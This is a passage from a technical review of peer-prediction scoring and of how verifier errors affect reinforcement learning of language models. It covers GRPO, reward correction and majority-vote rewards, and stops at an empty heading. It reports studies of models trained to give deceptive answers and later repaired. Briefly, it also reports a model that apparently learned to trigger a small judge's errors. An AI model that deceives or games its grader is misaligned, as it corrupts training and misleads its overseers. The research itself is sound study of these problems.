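Forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with the market prices, but this is weak evidence that either was accurate. Survey respondents and traders came from the same pool and saw the same summary of each claim, including its key statistics. If they all trusted the same statistic too much, the forecasts and prices would match and both be wrong. Earlier projects offer better evidence about the markets, because they had replication results for 104 studies. Market prices predicted the right outcome for 73% of them, and surveys without rewards were somewhat less accurate.

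### Paying people by peer score

In all 14 datasets, the researchers calculated the peer scores afterwards, so the results don't show how people behave when peer scores determine their pay. In 2014, Alice Gao and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers whose pay depended on a peer-prediction scheme drifted towards uninformative answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that participants were truthful more often when they received a fixed payment.

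A peer score gives people a reason to work out what others will say. A fixed payment gives them no reason to lie, but also no reason to make an effort, so it might do worse on tasks that require careful work. The 2016 paper suggests that peer scoring's multiple equilibria may be partly to blame, and presents a version in which no other equilibrium pays as much as honesty.

Lehmann calls the evidence on such mechanisms sparse and weak and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The main problem is that they are complex, and an incentive can't work if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. Most participants in a Bayesian truth serum, for example, would have to trust that honest answers earn them more.

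Simpler schemes have had better results. Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who each did ten forecasting tasks. They randomly assigned participants to a proper score against the truth, a reciprocal score or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no reward. However, participants in the reciprocal-scoring group predicted the forecasts of "superforecasters", a separate team with proven skill, rather than those of a group like their own. They could reasonably expect that team to be close to the truth, so the experiment is weaker evidence about groups of ordinary forecasters who predict one another.

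Lehmann also reviews two studies of scoring against a crowd's combined forecast. In one, on unlikely events, such scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In the other, people predicted the box-office revenues of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median prediction. They were much more accurate on other questions scored against the truth, but those questions may have been easier.

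### Checking a few answers instead

If an organiser can check some of the answers, peer scores may be unnecessary or even harmful. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016).

Suppose students grade each other's essays, and a teacher marks a random share c of them. Students get one point for each marked essay on which they match the teacher. Half the essays are good. A student who reads them passes 80% of the good ones and fails 70% of the bad ones, and so matches the teacher 75% of the time. A student who passes only long essays matches the teacher 50% of the time if length is unrelated to quality.

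If students get a fixed payment for the unmarked essays, reading earns 0.25c more per essay than going by length, whatever the other students do. Now suppose the unmarked essays instead pay by agreement minus chance, and everyone else goes by length. Going by length then earns 0.5 on each unmarked essay, while reading earns nothing. Reading is better only if

0.25c > 0.5(1 − c)

so the teacher would have to mark more than two thirds of the essays. If the effort of reading is worth 0.05 points per essay, the teacher must mark more than 20% with the fixed payment and more than 73% with the peer score. A bigger reward for matching the teacher lowers both thresholds, but the one for the peer score stays higher.

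The replication project also used spot checks, in what economists call a decision market. If a claim has a 5% chance of being selected for replication, the market multiplies the payoffs on it by 20 when it is selected and pays nothing otherwise. The expected payoff is then the same as if replication were certain. The organisers can test doubtful claims more often, provided every claim has some chance of selection.

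The project also shows why someone might still want peer scores. Replication is slow, and people may lose interest if they have to wait a year for a reward they will probably not get. Spot checks also can't be used for questions that nobody can ever check. But as defenders of peer scores can point out, their guarantees never covered shared clues such as essay length, which makes the guarantees hard to rely on when such clues are easy to find. An organiser who can check even a few per cent of answers has good reason to base payments on those checks and use peer scores to choose whose forecasts to trust.

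### Peer prediction for language models

AI developers face the same problem when they have no correct answers for training or testing a model. They often use another language model to judge its answers, but the judge may miss errors when the model being judged is more capable.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the judge's verdict with a peer score. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. If A is the answer to be predicted and B is the answer being scored, then B earns

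log P(A given B) − log P(A)

B therefore gets a high score if it helps the expert predict A.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size) less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

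This experiment was an easy test of the method, because three of the four copies were honest and the deceptive answers were in the minority. The same training had little effect on a model that hadn't learned to deceive, so it seems to have restored correct answers that the deceptive model could already produce, rather than teaching it new ones.

A weak expert was often an advantage. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a language-model judge, the judge was worse than random guessing at telling them from honest ones. Peer prediction, however, still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it sees because it can't solve the problem alone. A deceptive answer then worsens its predictions more and gets a lower score.

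The results were weaker on individual questions. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. The scores were also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's verdict |
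|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome, but this can't be the whole explanation. Scores that followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, and the comparison can't turn a positive correlation negative. Averages over whole subjects look better, with a correlation of 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but the correlation for general knowledge was −0.56.

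The method can also fail if enough models deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models outscored honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used peer scores to train three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. Feng and colleagues say that training on majority votes doesn't explain the gain.

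It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the peer score. The published formula trains each model on its own answer and gives more weight to less informative answers, those that are worse at predicting the reference, which is the opposite of what peer prediction usually does.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction needs peers whose errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far language models fall short of this condition. The study tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

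The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many judges join the panel, this number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the correlation falls.

The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this test and beat the panel on the other three. Because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs, some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

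Choosing models from different developers didn't eliminate the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and a panel with one model from each was worth only 1.9 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. The Dawid–Skene model, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote, at 70.7%.

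All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those. If their errors were independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. If these nine models served as peers for a tenth, the tenth model would have to contradict all of them to give the right answer on those 29 pairs, and a score based on agreement would penalise it for doing so.

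## What do a verifier's random and fixed errors do to reinforcement learning?

Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier marks each answer as right or wrong and the model gets a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model acting as a judge.

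A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

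### Why the best answer can stay best

A verifier with random errors accepts a right answer with probability 1 − e1 and a wrong one with probability e0. The expected reward is therefore

e0 + J × (true reward)

where the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same formula moved a forecaster's best report from p to q, but it does less harm here, because a model in RLVR chooses an answer instead of stating a probability. All that matters is which answer earns most. Suppose it can give an answer that is right with probability 0.9 or one that is right with probability 0.5. If e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, their expected rewards are 0.73 and 0.45. The better answer still earns more, as it does whenever J is positive, and nobody needs to know the error rates. (A model that must also state its confidence is back in the forecaster's position.)

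The errors shrink the learning signal. Subtracting the group's average reward removes e0 and leaves a difference of J between the average rewards of right and wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that their average advantages then differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are right, the errors in the example reduce this difference from 2, its value with a perfect verifier, to 1.4. If only 5% are right, they reduce it from 4.6 to 2.0, because most of the accepted answers are then false positives.

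### How often real verifiers are wrong

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the right answers, and 22% on a harder set of problems. For example, a rule may not recognise that "180 minutes" means the same as "3 hours". The checkers also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, so an error rate measured before training may not hold by the end.

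Language models that act as judges more often accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects the following error rates, from which J can be calculated. The first two rows both use the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
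| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model is an exception to the pattern. A verifier's settings can also matter as much as its type. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. Unit tests for code tend to accept wrong programs because they try only a few inputs.

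Few of these errors are random. A checker that wrongly rejects "180 minutes" once will reject it again. But random errors are the easiest to analyse, and most experiments have used them.

### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues model what GRPO does to a single question over time. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right. In the simplest version of their model, a changes at a rate proportional to

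(J/σ) · a²(1 − a)²

Everything except J is positive, so a rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, a only drifts. Training is slow on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, and a model that never gives a right answer can't start learning with any verifier.

They predict that when J is positive, errors slow training but don't change where it ends, which they call "rate, not fate." With J = 0.5, reaching the same accuracy takes roughly twice as many steps as without errors, but the slowdown can be much worse near the end of training. If the verifier never rejects right answers, the model's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If it rejects some right answers at random, the error rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times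 as long in total, compared with about three times as long when the verifier never rejects right answers.

To test the theoretical model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verdicts on its programs. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem and five runs per setting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

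| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as training without noise, because the noisy runs were still behind when it stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open what would have happened later. The training software may also have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. It gave a reward of zero to any answer that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives as answers grew longer.

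With a fixed training budget, a noisier verifier therefore produces a worse model. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by relative entropy and usually called a KL penalty. With this penalty, even unlimited training would not close the gap. Rad and colleagues show that training stops where the penalty balances the effect of the reward, which is weaker when J is smaller. Suppose a model starts with 20% right answers, and the penalty would stop it at 87% under a perfect verifier. By their equation, a verifier that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones would stop it at about 62%.

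Gupta and Joshi suggest that this explains some of the largest reported losses. In one study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring it recovered about 6 points.

### Flipping verdicts on purpose

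*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that models tolerate noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, so J was 0.2. Accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for clean rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips applied to whole questions, so the rewards for all answers to a question were reversed together. They add that the model learned nothing at 50% (J = 0), and that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts slow learning there.

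Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped whole groups in a similar way. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 programs per problem, and rewarded each program by the share of three unit tests it passed. The table gives the average score late in training on 90 other problems, from three to six runs per setting. The score was 0.487 before training.

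| Groups flipped | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Plesner and colleagues warn against inferring a safe noise threshold from these figures. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval accounts only for variation between runs, not for the uncertainty from having few test problems.

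Flipping a whole group is also a mild kind of noise. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so with 10% noise, nine groups in ten give the correct learning signal and one gives its opposite. Flipping individual programs at the same rate leaves only 18.5% of groups of 16 free of errors. The final score was 0.863 in two runs with individual flips, compared with 0.883 when whole groups were flipped and 0.884 without noise. Both kinds of flipping give the same raw expected reward, but their learning signals can be quite different at the same error rate. Comparisons between the types of noise rest mostly on one or two runs each.

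When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language-model judge, the score depended heavily on the judge's size. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct code. The decline is consistent with the model having learned to trigger the judge's errors, which random flips exclude by design.

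*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more computing power can make up for a noisy verifier by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with different numbers of answers per question. Accuracy stayed below that of clean training even with many more answers, and each increase helped less than the last. This is good reason to doubt that more computing power can make up for a bad verifier, but it doesn't directly test "rate, not fate", because more answers per question make each training step more reliable, whereas the theory is about what happens after more steps.

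### Are false positives or false negatives worse?

The experiments disagree on whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. In Rad and colleagues' test, accepting 70% of wrong programs did more damage than rejecting 70% of right ones. In the GSM8K study, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 500 steps each on sums of several decimal numbers, with random errors of one kind at a time, and got a different answer for each model.

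| Random errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20% of wrong answers accepted | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 50% of wrong answers accepted | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| 20% of right answers rejected | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50% of right answers rejected | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The J/σ formula may partly explain this result. When most answers are wrong, false positives affect more answers and raise σ more, so they weaken the signal more than false negatives do. The opposite holds when most answers are right. Rad and colleagues' model initially solved one problem in eight. At that success rate, their formula gives a signal more than twice as strong with the 70% false-negative rate as with the 70% false-positive rate. The advantage is smaller in groups of only eight, because false negatives leave many groups with no accepted answer. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result as support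 for the 1/t and 1/t² laws, but those laws predict slower learning with false negatives.

The same reasoning fits OLMo, which spent much of its training getting most sums right and suffered more from false negatives, but not Qwen, which also ended with high accuracy but suffered slightly more from false positives. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two rates and concluded that their design couldn't settle the question. For each group of programs, they drew once to decide whether to apply false positives and once to decide whether to apply false negatives. If they applied only one type of error, every program in the group got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group, so swapping the two rates made practically no difference.

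### Answer keys that are wrong every time

A wrong answer key is a case-dependent error. The verifier rewards the same wrong answer and rejects the right one each time the question comes up, so the mistakes don't average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied such keys using a data set that earlier researchers had built from the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of those answers were actually right, usually because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these, 16.4% of the total, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 questions.

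When every answer key was wrong, accuracy ended 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Training on these keys did no better than rewarding any answer written inside a box, the format the checker expects. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong to 9.8 points with all wrong. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had several attempts at each.

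Zhu and Kang blame a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong answer keys were mistakes that the model already tended to make, so it matched them easily and earned an average reward 149% higher than on clean data. Training then made those mistakes more likely and gave the model less reason to try other answers.

Flipping 40% of rewards can do little harm despite these losses, because "40% noise" means something different in each case. Reversing the verdicts on a question rewards every wrong answer to it, so J is −1 for that question. With a wrong key, the verifier still rejects most wrong answers. If a share m of the wrong answers match the key, J is −m. Flipping half the questions therefore brings the overall J to zero, while giving half of them wrong keys leaves it at about (1 − m)/2. That agrees with the results at 50%, where flips prevented learning, but with wrong keys the best of several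 training methods finished only about 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. At low rates, redrawn flips do less harm than wrong keys, because a question graded wrongly once will probably be graded correctly the next time.

A single J for the whole data set can't explain every result. When all the keys were the model's own mistakes, J was negative and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts collapse, yet the model still did better on first attempts than it had before training. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys, J was close to zero, so the theory predicts drift, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. The theory treats each question separately, so it leaves out what a model carries over from one question to the next, such as a habit of boxing its answers or of stopping early.

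Real data sets contain fixed errors too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a popular collection for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is probably the most relevant result for practitioners, because the mistakes were already in the data and not added for an experiment.

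The fixed errors of rule-based checkers are less harmful, because they reject right answers without rewarding any particular wrong one. *TinyV* (2025) finds that these rejections leave more groups with no accepted answer, and so no training signal, especially early in training, when right answers are scarce. The errors also tend to occur together. Suppose two of eight answers are right and the checker rejects 14% of right answers. If the rejections are independent, it will reject both about 2% of the time. If the two answers share a format, so that the checker rejects both or neither, it will reject both 14% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and further training with the rules alone didn't close the gap. Egashira and colleagues point out that if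 a checker rejects every right answer in some subject, the model can't learn anything about that subject.

### Gains from random rewards

Models can improve even when rewards contain no information about whether their answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model should only have drifted. Lv and colleagues similarly raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score above 70% by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answers.

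One explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

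Other researchers think that clipping favours answers the model already tends to give, which would help a model whose usual answers are good. A third group replies that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and reports that random rewards also improve other strong models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The contamination evidence is hard to dismiss, but contamination can't fully explain the gains if models that weren't trained on leaked problems also improve.

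Either way, these results weaken the case that RLVR is robust to noise. If a model can reach 70% on a test without anyone checking its answers, reaching 72% with 40% of the rewards flipped is weak evidence that it learns well from a noisy verifier. Plesner and colleagues have a milder version of this problem in their programming results, because they never flipped the penalty for failing to produce a block of code. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer in the right form.

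### Training on the model's own majority vote

When no answer key exists, developers can use the model's most common answer to each question as the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers in one study were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers are usually scattered, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it and the verifier correctly rejects them.

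That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a vote can reward most answers correctly and still train the model towards a mistake. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which two are right, three share the same mistake and eleven are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the three that share a mistake, so 11 of the 16 answers get the correct reward. But it rejects both right answers and accepts three of the fourteen wrong ones, which makes J about −0.21. On this question, training pushes the model towards the shared mistake.

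Majority-vote rewards can still work when the majority is right often enough. In a study that trained on a small set of problems, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another study, which used larger training sets, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, typically by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. As in peer prediction, rewarding agreement alone gives the full reward to a model that always repeats the same answer.

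Average accuracy can hide the damage for a while. Across three models in a further study, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, even though accuracy on first attempts stayed flat or rose. A limited amount of outside checking can prevent collapse. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

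## Do corrected rewards repair training?

A trainer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct its rewards much as a scorer corrects penalties. Let z be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The corrected reward is

(z − e0)/J

With e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. As with the corrected outcomes used to score forecasts, these rewards average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

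### Corrected rewards in games

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) applied this correction to simulated control tasks and video games, using the inverse of the error matrix when there were more than two reward levels. They proved that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, still finds the best strategy from corrected rewards. But their bound on the number of samples it needs grows as 1/J², so compared with J = 1, it roughly doubles at J = 0.7 and is 25 times as large at J = 0.2.

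One of their tests was CartPole, in which a simulated cart balances a pole and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. The researchers changed a share of these rewards, called the error rate, to −1. At an error rate of 70%, a step earns −0.4 on average, so dropping the pole at once maximises the recorded reward. DQN, a standard algorithm, averaged 17 points when it learned from the noisy rewards and 186 when it learned from the corrected ones. At an error rate of 10%, a step still earns 0.8 on average, and DQN reached 187 without correction.

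The correction matters in CartPole because the number of rewards depends on how long the game lasts. Adding a constant to each reward can therefore change whether continuing the game increases the total reward. A language model in RLVR gets one reward per answer, so adding a constant can't change which answer is best.

When the error rates were unknown, the researchers estimated them from repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation. They took the most common reward as the true one and counted the others as errors. This works only if the true reward never varies. On five Atari games with a 30% error rate, correcting rewards with these estimates raised the average score by 81%, but about 70% of that gain came from one game, Carnival. On Seaquest, the score fell from 409 to 262.

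*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes a successor that doesn't need the error matrix. While the main model trains, a second network learns to predict the distribution of recorded rewards from the situation, the action and its result. The method then shifts each recorded reward to the level the network predicts is most likely. Because the network can learn from similar situations, it doesn't need many examples of exactly the same one. The method was best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. It can still go wrong if a false reward is more common than the true one.

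### Why standard GRPO cancels the correction

In GRPO, the same correction has no effect. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the accepted ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. The correction changes the mean reward to 0.21 and the standard deviation to 0.62, but the advantages stay the same. GRPO subtracts the mean, which cancels any shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any positive rescaling.

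El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, repair this by changing the divisor. They correct the rewards as before, then estimate the standard deviation that the rewards would have had without errors. Let V be the sample variance of the corrected rewards in a group and m their mean. The estimated noise-free variance is

V − m·e1(1 − e1)/J² − (1 − m)·e0(1 − e0)/J²

The two subtracted terms are the variance that the verifier's errors add to right and wrong answers. In the example, the estimate is 0.223, so the divisor is 0.47 instead of 0.62, and the advantages become 2.27 and −0.76.

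The repair multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it can't change which answers training favours within the group, but it does change how much each group affects the training update. If the verifier accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage rises from 2.65 to 4.85, a larger increase than when it accepts two. Yet a verifier with a false positive rate of e0 = 0.1 would accept about one answer in eight even if all of them were wrong.

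The estimate can also be negative in small groups. El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of five, and with one of their reward models, the formula gives about −0.15 when the reward model accepts four of the five answers. The method then replaces the negative estimate with a small positive number.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is a simpler option. Corrected rewards then keep their scale, and the average gradient equals the one a perfect verifier would give. The table shows the accuracy of small models trained this way with randomly flipped verdicts. The MATH benchmark contains competition problems.

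| Model and benchmark | e0 and e1 | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 and 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4 and 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 and 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4 and 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 and 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
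| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 and 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the flipped verdicts with those of real reward models. On GSM8K, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

To estimate the error rates on GSM8K, they set aside a fifth of the training questions, about 1,494, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. With 747 answers of each kind, their bound puts the estimate of J within 0.108 of the true value with 95% confidence, a relative error of up to 23.5% for one reward model and 18.4% for the other. The bound is conservative, since the ordinary standard error is only about 0.02. A bigger concern is that the altered answers may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a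 model makes during training.

### Debiasing or a bigger step?

With Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean already removes e0, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same error rates for every question, so this factor stayed constant throughout a run. They also used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels a constant factor.

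The correction does change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The penalty had a fixed weight of 0.01, so correcting the rewards at J = 0.7 should do about the same as leaving them alone and lowering that weight to 0.007. A cap on the size of the gradient makes the match inexact. The correction repairs a real problem, because errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, and Rad and colleagues showed that training then stops at a lower accuracy. But a trainer could get much the same benefit by trying several penalty weights, without knowing the error rates. The published experiments don't compare the two approaches.

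The correction raised accuracy in all 22 of the main comparisons with Dr. GRPO, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing bias. Removing bias should at best match the result of perfect rewards, but Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

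A shorter test of clipping suggests that the correction helps by enlarging training steps. If so, a tight limit on step size should remove most of the benefit. At e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, the correction added 6.7 points without clipping, 4.0 with standard clipping and 1.1 with very tight clipping. However, standard clipping didn't always shrink the gain. At e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.4, the correction added 5.6 points without clipping and 7.7 with standard clipping, but tight clipping turned the gain into a loss of 1.2 points.

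The GRPO results give an idea of how much single runs vary. All of them are for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

| Source of the rewards | Uncorrected | Mean corrected | Mean and spread corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts, e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

GRPO cancels a correction of the mean, so the first two columns should be the same. They differ by as much as 3.7 points, more than any gain from the full correction in this table. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, the drop to 72.8% is more likely to be variation between runs, though they interpret it as evidence that the spread needs correcting too.

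Training may need little repair when error rates are low. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using ordinary GRPO with no correction. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from training with accurate verdicts. With 30% flipped, two runs achieved 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of questions. These percentages are rough because there was only one run with accurate verdicts.

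Hou's explanation is that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the shrinkage caused by symmetric errors, and that Adam would cancel it anyway. The first claim is wrong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, which doesn't shrink along with the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. If half the answers are right and 10% of verdicts are flipped, that difference falls from 1 to 0.8 while the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Adam can cancel a change in the overall size of the gradient, but not a fall in its signal-to-noise ratio.

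### Reweighting the gradient

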